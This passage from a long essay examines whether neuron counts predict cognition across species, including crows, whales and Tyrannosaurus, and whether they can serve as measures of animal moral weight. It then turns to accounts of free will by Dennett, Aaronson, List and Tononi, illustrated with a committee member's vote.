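The cerebellum seems to play a similar role in agency. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes evidence that it compares the expected results of a movement with the actual ones. In early studies, part of it became more active when people moved and didn't feel the touch they expected, or when the effect of an action came late. This comparison may help people feel that they are the ones acting. But the patients without a cerebellum still hold jobs and bring up children, so they can act towards goals. The cerebellum may make goal-directed action smoother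 and contribute to the feeling of being in control without being what makes a person an agent.

The cerebellum could contribute more to intelligence. *Small but Mighty* proposes that it helps the cortex learn from few examples by predicting events and correcting mistakes. The paper compares the cerebellum to a supporting actor because people with cerebellar damage can usually still move and speak, but with poorer timing.

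### Counting only cortical neurons

A defender of neuron counts can accept all this and exclude the cerebellum from the count, in both humans and elephants. For humans, the relevant number would then be the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex.

Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex, are a problem for this proposal if the number is meant to measure consciousness. Merker, whose midbrain theory relies partly on such children, spent a week with several of them. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, they giggled, played with toys and responded emotionally to what happened around them. Merker believes they are conscious. The philosopher Matthias Michel, who thinks experience requires a cortex or something like it, replies that people can respond to things without being conscious of them, as in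 blindsight.

The children can't describe what they experience, and some have a little cortex left, so they are weaker evidence than the patients without a cerebellum. Their cases make it risky to assume that only cortical neurons matter, but they don't show that the cortex is unnecessary for experience.

Leaving the cerebellum out of a neuron count also needs a justification. If the reason is that cortical neurons interact more widely, or send signals back to one another, the count depends on a judgment about which structure matters. The number of cortical neurons could still be useful for comparing brains that share this structure, but it wouldn't explain why a count should include those neurons and exclude the cerebellum's 69 billion.

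## Crows, elephants and Tyrannosaurus: does neuron number predict cognition?

Leaving the cerebellum out of a neuron count is defensible if the number of neurons in the cortex predicts animals' cognitive abilities better than brain size or total neuron number does, even if no one can yet explain why those neurons matter most. Herculano-Houzel has made this case for the cortex in mammals and for the pallium, its counterpart in birds. Her argument relies on a method of counting neurons that is quick enough to compare hundreds of species.

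### How to count the neurons in a brain

In the older method, stereology, researchers count cells in a sample of thin slices and scale up. The result can be far off if the sample is too small, because neurons are packed more tightly in some places than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by turning the brain into a liquid, a method called the isotropic fractionator.

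Researchers cut the brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so that a small sample represents the whole. They then add a dye that makes the nuclei glow and count those in a tiny volume under a microscope. To find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, they add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells.

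Suppose 100 nanolitres of the liquid contain 200 nuclei. That is 2 million per millilitre, so 50 millilitres contain 100 million nuclei. If 30% of them have the protein, the piece of brain had 30 million neurons.

Repeated counts of the same liquid usually differ by less than 10%, but many species are represented by a single animal. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted one or two animals from each of eight carnivore species. They argue that this is enough because species differ much more than individuals do. That is reasonable for a ferret and a lion, whose cortical counts differ by a factor of 14, but not for a lion and a dog. The paper's title relies on one golden retriever, which had more cortical neurons than the lion. The average for the two dogs was 528 million, slightly below the lion's 545 million.

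The counts also revealed that a larger cortex doesn't gain neurons at the same rate in every group. The relationship between the mass of the cortex, M, and its number of neurons, N, has the form:

M = kNᵃ

The constant k and the exponent a differ between groups. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives an exponent of 1.09 for primates and 1.58 for other mammals. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy in primates and about 38 times as heavy in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel thinks this is the main reason large-brained primates outperform other mammals with brains of similar size.

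### Elephants, whales and bears

| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.3 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 0.25 billion |
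| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Elephants have much heavier brains than humans and far more neurons in total. Minke whales also have much heavier brains than humans. Humans rank first only in the last column, with about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which come next among the primates. Ravens also rank above dogs in that column, although a dog's brain is six times as heavy.

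Until recently, whales also seemed to be a serious counterexample to the cortical count. Researchers using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the minke estimate by dividing the cortex from the right half of one adult male's brain into 148 blocks and counting the neurons in each. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion, a quarter of the earlier estimate and very close to the 3.4 billion they would expect in a non-primate cortex of that mass. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion.

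This is a success for the number-based account, because the prediction could have failed. Kai Caspar and colleagues had cited the high whale figures to support their doubt that neuron counts reveal much about cognition, but they withdraw that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. The pilot whale's count remains uncertain, since the new figure of about 3 billion is only a prediction from related species.

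A brown bear's cortex is nine times as heavy as a cat's but has the same number of neurons. A raccoon's brain is the size of a cat's, but its cortex has more neurons, 438 million. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that large carnivores can't get enough food to support both a big body and more neurons. If cortical neurons predict cognition, bears should perform about as well as cats and worse than raccoons. Comparing the three species would be a good test of the theory, but the bear count comes from one animal and should be repeated first.

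The minke whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as the raven has pallial neurons, but it is hard to give a whale the tests used on ravens. For many of the animals with the largest brains, researchers know the number of neurons much better than what the animals can do.

### Self-control in apes and crows

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest experimental comparisons of animal cognition. They tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates but also including dogs, elephants, pigeons and sparrows.

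In one task, the animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in through an open end. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food and bumping into the wall. In the other task, the animal got used to finding food hidden in one container, then watched the experimenter move it to another. To succeed, it had to resist going back to the first container.

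Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score, ahead of brain size relative to body size. The great apes were among the top performers. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

Few of the 36 species were birds, and none were crows or ravens. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to three species in the crow family. Ravens went to the open end in every trial, jackdaws in 97% and New Caledonian crows in 92%. Great apes had scored about the same, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as heavy as a raven's. When the researchers compared only birds, brain size still predicted performance.

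Neuron counts may explain both results. Most of MacLean's species were primates, in which cortical neurons increase almost in proportion to the mass of the cortex, so a bigger brain is a good sign of more neurons. The same is true to some extent within birds. But birds pack their neurons much more densely, so anyone who compares a raven with an ape by brain mass will underestimate the raven.

This reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. Gorillas and orangutans have around 8 billion cortical neurons, nearly seven times as many as a raven has in its pallium. A jackdaw has only about 490 million, fewer than the average dog in the table, but scored 97%. The cylinder task may be too easy to separate the best species. If apes and ravens both score nearly 100%, a harder test might still favour the apes. The crows also took only one of MacLean's two tasks, so their results don't show how well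 they would cope when food moves from one container to another.

Herculano-Houzel has reported that the number of cortical or pallial neurons correlates with cognitive performance across primates and birds. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* points out that the analysis did not account for shared ancestry. Ten closely related monkey species may all have many neurons and good self-control because they inherited both from the same ancestor, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

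### Near and distant relatives

Caspar and colleagues list Barron and Mourmourakis among the researchers who doubt that neuron count alone is decisive, especially for distantly related animals. Barron and Mourmourakis accept that species with more neurons tend to do better on some tests, but object that this correlation weakens as researchers include more kinds of animals. If neuron number were the main cause of differences in cognition, one would expect a more varied sample to make the pattern clearer.

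Neuron count could rank species correctly within each group but not across groups. Suppose monkeys with 1, 2 and 3 billion neurons score 20, 40 and 60 on a test, while birds with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion also score 20, 40 and 60. A bird with 1 billion neurons would then do as well as a monkey with 2 billion, and a bird with 1.5 billion would do better than that monkey. To predict a score, you would need to know the animal's group as well as its neuron count.

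Barron and Mourmourakis attribute such differences to the way neurons are connected. In models of neural networks, adding a layer, adding a pathway or changing the pattern of connections can each affect cognition differently. On this view, the effect of extra neurons depends on where they are added.

A defender of neuron counts could answer that distant relatives also differ in their eyes, limbs, appetites and laboratory behaviour. These differences make it harder to give them equivalent tests, and could weaken the correlation even if neuron number were what mattered. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* also criticises Barron and Mourmourakis for using unreliable methods to estimate many of their neuron counts, although it agrees with their general conclusion. These are good reasons not to treat the weaker correlation as proof that wiring is responsible, but they don't make neuron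 counts any better for comparing a crow with a monkey.

The best measure also depends on the ability. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022) report in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* that earlier work linked self-control to absolute brain size, but tool use, innovation and social learning to brain size relative to the body. They combined results from 672 animals to study how well 33 species of birds and mammals can tell a larger quantity from a smaller one. For each species, they calculated the Weber fraction, w, which measures how imprecise its sense of number is. In their model, an animal represents a number n with a typical error of w × n, so an animal with a w of 0.2 represents 10 with a typical error of 2.

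The two strongest predictors of a species' precision were the density of neurons in its cortex or pallium and its performance on other cognitive tests. This supports the idea that we can learn something from neurons that we can't learn from brain size. But unlike the number of neurons, density is partly a matter of structure, because it depends on how close together the neurons are.

The study could not test neuron number very well, because measured counts were available for only 12 species. For other primates, the researchers calculated the number of cortical neurons from the mass of the brain, m, in grams:

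N = 37.8 million × m^0.891

This gives a 100-gram brain 2.3 billion cortical neurons. Two monkeys with equally heavy brains automatically get the same number, so their results can't show whether neurons or brain mass matters more.

Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that used measured neuron counts throughout and allowed for shared ancestry. In it, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with more neurons, whether in absolute number or relative to body size, were more likely to invent new ways of feeding in the wild. This is good evidence that neuron number predicts this one ability in birds, but nobody has shown that the result extends to other abilities or other animals.

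Body size complicates the argument further. Caspar and colleagues calculate that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and 90% among primates. Some of the extra neurons in large animals may therefore control bigger muscles or process signals from more skin. Herculano-Houzel replies, in effect, that body size predicts neuron number poorly across groups, since a crow has far more neurons than a lizard of the same weight. There are exceptions within groups too. A gorilla is heavier than a person but has half as many cortical neurons, and a bear has the same number as a cat despite weighing about 78 times as much. A correlation with body size also can't show what the neurons do, because an animal could use the same neurons to move a large body and to solve problems.

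Comparing members of one species avoids many of these difficulties, because they have similar bodies and similarly organised brains. The results so far are mixed. Findings from guppies bred for larger or smaller brains fit the idea that more neurons improve cognition, but a study of laboratory mice found no such relationship. There is evidence of a moderate effect in people, but it differs between men and women, and the researchers had to estimate neuron numbers from other features of brain anatomy.

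None of these studies is a strong test of differences between species. Breeding guppies for brain size could change more than their neuron counts. Mice differ so little that experience or mood on the day could easily hide an effect. A slight difference in neuron number between two mice is also very different from a tenfold difference between two primates.

### How many neurons did Tyrannosaurus have?

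If neuron counts predict cognition, they might help researchers infer the mental abilities of animals that nobody can test. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2022; final journal version 2023), Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had up to 3.3 billion neurons in its forebrain, about as many as a baboon. She concluded that the animal was long-lived and capable of flexible thought. According to ScienceAlert, she announced on social media that it "had what it takes to build tools" and even a culture.

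Researchers make the estimate in three steps. They measure the space inside a fossil skull and work out how heavy the brain was. Then they compare the brain with the body to decide whether the animal was more like a bird or a reptile. Finally, they apply the relationship between brain mass and neuron number found in living members of that group.

*How smart was T. rex?*, a 2024 paper by Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, challenged every step of Herculano-Houzel's argument. Her highest estimate assumed that the brain filled the whole braincase, as it nearly does in birds. In adult alligators and crocodiles, blood vessels, membranes and fluid take up much of that space. Caspar and colleagues think *T. rex* was similar, with a brain that filled 31% to 42% of the braincase.

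They also disputed the comparison with birds. Herculano-Houzel had treated theropods, the mostly meat-eating dinosaurs from which birds descend, as a single group with brains as large for their bodies as those of birds. When Caspar and colleagues separated the theropods closest to birds from the rest, only those closest to birds had brains that large. The others, including *T. rex*, had brains about as large as expected for reptiles of their size.

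The choice of group matters because neuron density varies so much. A painted turtle, a short-tailed shrew and a small songbird called the goldcrest all have brains of about 0.37 grams. The turtle has 14 million neurons, the shrew 59 million and the goldcrest 164 million. For a brain of M grams, the relationships that Caspar and colleagues derived for forebrain neurons are approximately:

reptiles: N = 12.3 million × M^0.655

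birds: N = 41.9 million × M^0.717

The table gives the estimates for one *T. rex* skull. The top row uses Herculano-Houzel's own, slightly different versions of the two relationships.

| Assumption about the brain | Brain mass | Neurons if like a reptile | Neurons if like a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel: fills the braincase | 343 g | 446 million | 3.3 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues: fills 42% | 160 g | 342 million | 1.6 billion |
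| Caspar and colleagues: fills 31% | 118 g | 280 million | 1.3 billion |

Changing the assumed brain size alters the neuron estimate by a factor of less than three, while using birds instead of reptiles as the model alters it by a factor of four to eight. Depending on these assumptions, someone who judged cognition by neuron number alone could compare the same skull to a baboon, a raven or a cat.

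*Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* repeated the calculation with a method that uses the animal's position in the family tree. For reptile-like neurons, the estimate was about 378 million, with a 95% range from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. The range is wide because *T. rex* is far from any living animal on the tree. The paper also identifies the choice between bird and reptile as the main source of disagreement.

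Even if the estimate of 3.3 billion neurons were reliable, it would not support the claim about tools. Wild baboons, to which *T. rex* was compared, rarely use tools. An animal's ability to make things also depends on its limbs, and *T. rex* had tiny arms and an enormous head.

Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) criticised both sides in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*. They agreed with Caspar and colleagues that dinosaurs' neuron numbers are very hard to estimate, but thought we could learn a good deal from the numbers if we knew them. They also thought the debate had neglected what cognition is for. Warm-blooded animals burn more energy and need more food, so they may have evolved brains with more neurons to help them search for it. If so, a warm-blooded dinosaur might have had abilities that living reptiles lack.

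Caspar and some of the same colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. They call the general idea sound but find little support for it in fossils. Several lines of evidence suggest that theropods were already warm-blooded in the Triassic period, yet some theropod lineages had small, reptile-like brains about 150 million years later. Some cold-blooded fish have very densely packed neurons. Caspar and colleagues also examine 16 articles that Jensen and colleagues had cited as evidence for a close link between forebrain neurons and cognition, and say that none looked at neuron counts directly.

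Fossil braincases preserve a brain's size better than its internal organisation, so these cases can't show that a small brain had few neurons or simple abilities. But they do make it risky to infer that an animal had a bird's neuron density just because it was warm-blooded. In Tet Zoo's *The Continuing Debate on Dinosaur Cognition*, Darren Naish, who worked on both critiques, says that dinosaurs' cognition probably overlapped with that of turtles, lizards and crocodiles as well as birds. He adds that this is no insult to dinosaurs, because living reptiles learn better than people used to think.

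Jensen's and Caspar's groups now agree that existing estimates are too imprecise to show how *T. rex* thought. They still disagree about how much an accurate count would tell us. Measuring neurons and behaviour in many more living species might settle that question, but more fossils can't.

### Weighing animals' welfare

People who want to reduce animal suffering sometimes have to compare very different animals, such as when deciding whether to spend money on helping chickens or fish. Some have suggested using neuron counts as a rough guide to how much each animal's welfare matters. If moral weight were proportional to the total number of neurons, one person would matter as much as 106,000 honeybees, and one elephant as much as three people.

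Counting only cortical neurons would give an elephant about a third of the weight of a person. A bee would have no weight unless someone decided which part of its brain to treat as a cortex. The result depends heavily on which neurons one includes, though this doesn't prove that neuron counts are irrelevant. A count that predicts self-control may not be the right one for assessing suffering.

Rethink Priorities considered three ways neuron counts might be connected to moral weight. One is through intelligence, but a more intelligent animal doesn't necessarily suffer more.

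Another argument is that additional neurons produce more experience, or more intense pleasure and pain. Rethink Priorities thinks many versions of this argument conflict with what is known about how brains work. Pain does not seem to increase with every added neuron. Some neurons reduce pain when active, so having more of them could make an animal suffer less.

The remaining argument is that welfare depends on capacities that need a minimum number of neurons, as pain seems to. But Rethink Priorities found no straightforward evidence that, among animals with enough neurons for a capacity, those with more neurons have more of what matters for welfare.

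Each of these arguments could still be partly right, so Rethink Priorities recommends a weighted score that combines neuron counts with evidence about specific capacities.

A supporter of neuron counts could reply that a list of capacities has its own problems. Researchers have to choose which capacities to include and how much weight to give each, and a simple yes or no hides differences of degree. A bee and a chimpanzee might both get a yes for learning from harm, even if the chimpanzee's suffering is much richer. Counting neurons involves fewer such decisions. This criticism is fair, but it mainly shows that neurons are easier to measure. That doesn't make their number a better measure, since body weight is even easier to obtain.

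Supporters of neuron counts also have to decide how quickly moral weight should rise with the number of neurons. If it rose with the square root of that number instead of in direct proportion, a person would count for as much as 326 bees, not 106,000. The counts alone give no reason to prefer either rule.

A more unusual defence is that a large brain might contain many conscious subsystems, each with experiences that the animal as a whole can't report. The cerebellum, for example, might have experiences separate from the person's. A brain with more neurons could have room for more of these subsystems. Rethink Priorities argued against acting on this possibility in a separate report. Even if such subsystems existed, their number would depend on how the brain was divided up, so two brains with the same number of neurons could contain very different numbers of them.

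## A human decision: many degrees of freedom or the right kind of control

Ruth sits on a committee that is voting on a proposal she thinks is right but knows is unpopular. When the chair asks who is in favour, she raises her hand. Most people would say she did this of her own free will. They wouldn't say so if she had been asleep and a stray burst of activity in her spinal cord had lifted her arm, even if the movement looked the same.

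Ruth has the same number of neurons in both cases, so that number can't explain the difference. But another number, how many degrees of freedom a person has, is important in Daniel Dennett's well-known account of free will.

### Millions of degrees of freedom

In the interview *Our Brains, Our Selves* (Tufts Now, 2020), Dennett says, "You have millions of degrees of freedom." Few of these are in the body. An arm, leaving out the hand, has about seven: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three in the forearm and wrist. Most come from what a person can think about. While the chair reads out the proposal, Ruth could be thinking about its cost, her lunch or a novel she hopes to write. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), Dennett suggests that invertebrates, by contrast, may have no degrees of freedom beyond feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating and a few extras such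 as exploring and sleeping.

Nobody has measured these numbers. Dennett points out that experimenters restrict what their subjects can do to get clean data, which hides the differences he has in mind. The numbers also depend on what you count. A dial with a million positions has only one degree of freedom, and the ability to think about any of a million topics might also be one degree of freedom with a million values. A bumblebee that rolls a ball to get sugar could count as feeding or as doing something new. But Dennett's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people have far more options to manage than other animals.

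Degrees of freedom do not amount to freedom unless the options they provide are managed. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) gives the example of a drone, which can move in several directions, turn, and tilt. Each of these degrees of freedom is an opportunity for control, or a need for it, and any that the operator cannot adjust will be out of control. Extra degrees of freedom on their own therefore make a drone harder to fly. During an epileptic seizure, Ruth's arm would have the same seven degrees of freedom as when she votes, but she would control none of them.

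Counting the controls doesn't answer the question either. The pilot of a hot-air balloon has one main control, a heater that changes the balloon's height. Winds at different heights often blow in different directions. An experienced pilot can use knowledge of these winds to make up for the missing controls, steering across country by rising or sinking into the right wind.

Dennett also distinguishes control from causation. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight, but nobody can correct its path if a gust of wind then pushes it off course. A drone's operator can see the drone drifting and steer it back. To do this, the operator needs feedback, meaning information about what the drone is doing that arrives in time to affect what it does next. Ruth's vote involves several kinds of feedback. Signals from her muscles help her guide her arm, and if she realises that she misheard the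 proposal, she can put her hand down.

In this account, having many degrees of freedom creates a problem that control has to solve. A bullet with a million independently spinning parts would be no freer than an ordinary one.

Dennett denies that the brain has a "boss neuron" or any other central controller, so on his view nothing in Ruth's head steers her as the operator steers the drone. Groups of neurons with opposite tendencies compete, and whichever group wins directs behaviour for a while. In Ruth's case, some might push her towards keeping quiet and others towards voting as she thinks right. Dennett compares the result to a network of electrical generators, which together can hold a steadier frequency than any of them could alone. Engineers say that such a network has a virtual governor because it behaves as if a single device were regulating it, although none does.

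This competition often goes badly. Dennett writes in his abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018) that people never really solve the problem of controlling all their degrees of freedom. They learn tricks, though, for influencing their own later behaviour. If Ruth suspects she'll lose her nerve, she can tell a friend beforehand how she means to vote, so that backing down would be embarrassing.

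Dennett's favourite summary of free will came from the four-year-old daughter of the computer scientist John McCarthy. When asked to do something, she replied, "I can, but I won't." She recognised an option and was able to turn it down. Dennett thinks responsible agency consists of these two abilities, whether or not the laws of physics fix everything that happens.

Why Evolution Is True's blog post *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) objects that all weighing of options can be seen as "neural coercion". On this view, someone who signs a mortgage because their spouse wants the house and someone who signs because they want it themselves are under different kinds of pressure. Both decisions have causes, but if every cause counts as coercion, the word no longer distinguishes a colleague who persuades Ruth from one who threatens to have her sacked. People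 who think both colleagues work through her neurons still need a way to mark that difference.

Brincker (2015) writes in *Evolution Beyond Determinism* that many philosophers think Dennett's view amounts to hard determinism, which holds that earlier events fix everything we do and so leave us no free will. Dennett replies that even if Ruth could not have done otherwise from a god's point of view, she had real options from her own limited one, and her thinking about them helped produce the vote.

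Brincker objects that two parts of Dennett's view don't fit together well. Dennett says freedom evolved gradually as organisms came to regulate themselves, but he also seems to assume that reality has a bottom layer of simple parts whose behaviour determines everything else. Brincker suggests that there may be no such layer, only interactions at every level. This might give whole organisms a larger role in causing what happens, though Brincker presents the idea as a neglected possibility, not something physics has established.

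### A machine with two states and a predictor with infinitely many

If the chair knew exactly which remark would make Ruth change her mind, he could steer her as an operator steers a drone. Dennett concludes that people need some privacy of thought to protect their self-control. He also thinks many have exaggerated this need into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will doesn't require.

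*The Ammann Hypothesis*, an online post that credits its main idea to Nora Ammann, gives unpredictability a much larger role. It begins with a fox chasing a hare and argues that the fox needs the larger brain, because it has to predict the hare, while the hare only has to be hard to predict. The post then describes a hypothetical animal that predicts the world around it, including its own actions. If its actions are harder to predict than to produce, it will be uncertain what it is going to do. It might experience this as a mysterious force choosing its actions and call that force free will.

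The post illustrates the gap with a machine that has two states, A and B, and prints a symbol at every step. From A, it either stays or moves to B, each with probability ½, and prints 0 either way. From B, it either stays and prints 0 or returns to A and prints 1, again each with probability ½. An observer sees only the symbols.

Whenever the machine prints a 1, the observer knows that it is now in A. Suppose it then prints n zeros. It may have moved to B on the first of those steps, or the second, or any other up to the nth, or it may still be in A. That makes n + 1 possible histories. They are equally likely, because each consists of n steps that had a chance of ½. The machine is in B at the end of n of them, so the chance that it is now in B is n/(n + 1). From B it prints a 1 half the time, which gives:

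P(next symbol is 1) = n / (2(n + 1))

| Zeros since the last 1 | Chance that the machine is in B | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 |

The chance rises towards ½ as n grows and is different for every n. To be exactly right, a predictor that moves from state to state, as the machine does, therefore needs a separate state for every possible number of zeros. Since that number has no upper limit, the predictor needs infinitely many states, even though the machine has only two.

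This is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the post points out that a predictor can count the zeros and apply the formula. Counting a run of n zeros takes about log₂ n binary digits, or 20 for a million zeros. A predictor that stops counting at nine zeros needs only ten states, and its estimates are always within five percentage points of the true value. The post's defence is that a gap remains even if it isn't infinite. Factoring is a clearer example of a gap. Multiplying 83 by 89 to get 7,387 is easy, but someone who sees only 7,387 must factor it to predict which two primes produced it. With much longer primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes extremely hard.

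The number of variables needed to predict a system therefore doesn't measure the system's own complexity. If neuroscientists needed a million variables to predict Ruth's vote, that wouldn't show that her decision involved a million variables. Conversely, a friend who knows Ruth's principles might predict her vote from one or two facts, although her brain has billions of neurons.

The two-state machine also shows why unpredictability isn't enough for free will, since it has no goals and can't be said to choose anything. The behaviour of the flies in the white drum, a more lifelike case, was also hard to predict but not clearly free. The hypothesis might explain why a choice feels open to the person making it. It works less well as an account of freedom itself, because it implies that Ruth would have less free will if she had known for weeks how she would vote. Many people would say that someone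 so sure of her reasons was more in control.

### Unpredictability beyond probabilities

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson proposes a much stricter kind of unpredictability. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the chance of decay within the next hour. Aaronson calls such a system mechanistic. To be free in his sense, a system must be unpredictable in a way that nobody can reliably describe even with probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

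The two-state machine fails this test, even though its perfect predictor needs infinitely many states, because the formula gives the exact chance of each symbol. Aaronson would also like to exclude the weather, which is chaotic but can be forecast with reliable probabilities. Ruth has this freedom only if no possible forecaster could assign her a 70% chance of voting yes and be right about 70% of the time in cases like hers. The forecaster could use any physically possible method that didn't destroy her brain. Her freedom therefore doesn't depend on how much any particular observer knows.

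Quantum physics might make people unpredictable in this way. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details can grow into differences in what a brain does, it might be impossible to copy those details well enough to predict the brain's behaviour. Scientists don't yet know whether brains work like this. Aaronson explores the "freebit picture", in which freedom comes from the universe's starting conditions instead of from exceptions to its laws. He remains sceptical of it and claims only that it makes sense and could turn out to be false, as it would if brains proved as predictable as ordinary computers with random-number generators.

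Aaronson tends to see Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient, much as one might think that a conscious being must at least be able to behave intelligently. He distinguishes between a choice being free from outside constraint and its being willed by the person who makes it. He thinks science can't test whether a choice is willed, because a sceptic could always say that the real decider was God or the universe.

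Yet it isn't obvious that this kind of uncertainty is even necessary. Suppose scientists scanned Ruth's brain tomorrow and found that they could give accurate odds on how she would vote. She would still have understood the proposal, weighed it up and acted on her own judgment. Learning that her brain contained uncertainty that probabilities can't describe wouldn't give her any more control over her hand. Aaronson's proposal does make one part of the debate testable, and the answer would matter a lot to anyone hoping to copy a mind. But the proposal concerns the kind of uncertainty in a system, so it doesn't depend directly on how many parts the system has or how many states its predictor has.

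### Alternatives at the level of the agent

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) builds on Dennett's work but makes the requirements for free will more explicit. Ruth must be an intentional agent, which means she pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. She must have alternative possibilities to choose from. She must also have causal control, so that her beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what she does. A sleepwalker doesn't meet these conditions, which is why a court would treat harm they cause differently from a planned crime.

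Not everyone thinks free will requires alternatives. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when the church asked him to renounce his criticisms. We still hold Luther responsible for refusing. List replies that Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The same may be true of Ruth if she feels she has to vote for the proposal.

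The harder problem is how anyone could have alternatives if the state of their brain fixes what happens next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose, unrealistically, that Ruth's brain has only four detailed states that count as being undecided. Two lead to her raising her hand, and two to her keeping it down. Given the detailed state, only one outcome is possible. But being undecided is compatible with all four states, so given only that description, both outcomes are possible. List argues that free will requires alternatives at this higher level, because that is where we explain what people do by their reasons. On this view, a process can be deterministic in its details and still leave an agent with real options.

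Tononi and colleagues object that this makes freedom a matter of ignorance, since Ruth is in one detailed state whether or not anyone knows which. Similarly, "someone tossed the coin" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the coin's exact speed and spin settle the result, but nobody thinks that the coin has a choice. List can answer that the coin has no beliefs or goals and so fails his other conditions. That answer distinguishes Ruth from the coin, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that her options must still be open once every physical detail is in place. List's argument depends largely on whether possibility at the level of the agent is the right kind, and the example of the four states can't show that it is.

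List's condition about control makes a stronger case for looking at the higher level. He calls Ruth's intention to vote yes a difference-making cause of her raising her hand if she wouldn't have raised it without that intention and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention.

Ruth's intention passes both tests, but the exact pattern of activity in her brain fails the first, because a slightly different pattern could have amounted to the same intention. Potter and Mitchell reasoned similarly about a neuron that fires above a threshold. One well-chosen variable can therefore explain an action better than an exact description with billions of variables. It can also be more useful in practice, because someone who wants Ruth to vote differently will usually do better by giving her new information than by trying to alter her neurons directly.

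List adds that the social sciences depend on treating people as agents who choose. Political scientists explain votes by assuming that voters had several options and compared them. Without that assumption, they would have to explain elections the way physicists explain the spread of heat. This dependence is some evidence that choices are real, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity is real. A sceptic can reply that an assumption may be useful without being true, or that these explanations need choices only in a sense the sceptic already accepts.

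List would not credit a thermostat or a chess computer with free will, even though one could describe either as choosing, because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is arguably simpler. He thinks human behaviour often can't be explained without referring to choices, and that the same could be true of an artificial system too complex to explain in any other practical way.

This answer makes size relevant again, since systems with more parts are often harder to explain mechanically. It also seems to make free will depend on how well others can explain a person's behaviour. Would Ruth lose her free will if a future scientist could predict and explain everything she did from her neurons? List could say no, since her intention would still pass his two tests. He also allows that the usefulness of an explanation may only indicate the underlying capacity, as a driving licence indicates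 an ability to drive. But then we can't rule out the thermostat just because we have a simpler way to describe it. We would have to specify what it lacks, which brings back the disagreements over self-maintenance and adaptation.

List doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks companies and other well-organised groups can meet his conditions. Ruth's committee might therefore have free will, in addition to that of its members, when it adopts or rejects the proposal.

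### Only what exists can cause

Integrated information theory leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about the committee. According to the theory, among any overlapping groups of units, only the most integrated one, called the complex, is conscious. Here the complexes are in the members' brains, so the committee isn't conscious. Tononi and colleagues hold that free will requires consciousness plus four abilities, so the committee can't have free will either.

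| What free will requires besides consciousness | What Ruth has to be able to do | How she might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Imagine voting either way | She votes as instructed, and it never occurs to her that she could do otherwise |
| Reasons | Weigh the case for each option | Indoctrination makes her choose almost by reflex |
| Decision | Make up her mind and form an intention | Someone uses a magnetic field to make the neurons involved in her decision fire |
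| Control | Carry out what she decided | A sudden panic overwhelms her, or someone holds her arm down |

Dennett and List could accept most of this table, but Tononi and colleagues disagree with them about what makes the decision Ruth's. Tononi and colleagues think accounts like Dennett's and List's preserve only a convenient way of talking, because these accounts treat Ruth's neurons as the basic reality and her decisions as dependent on them. If the neurons already do all the causing, her decision is "carried along for the ride".

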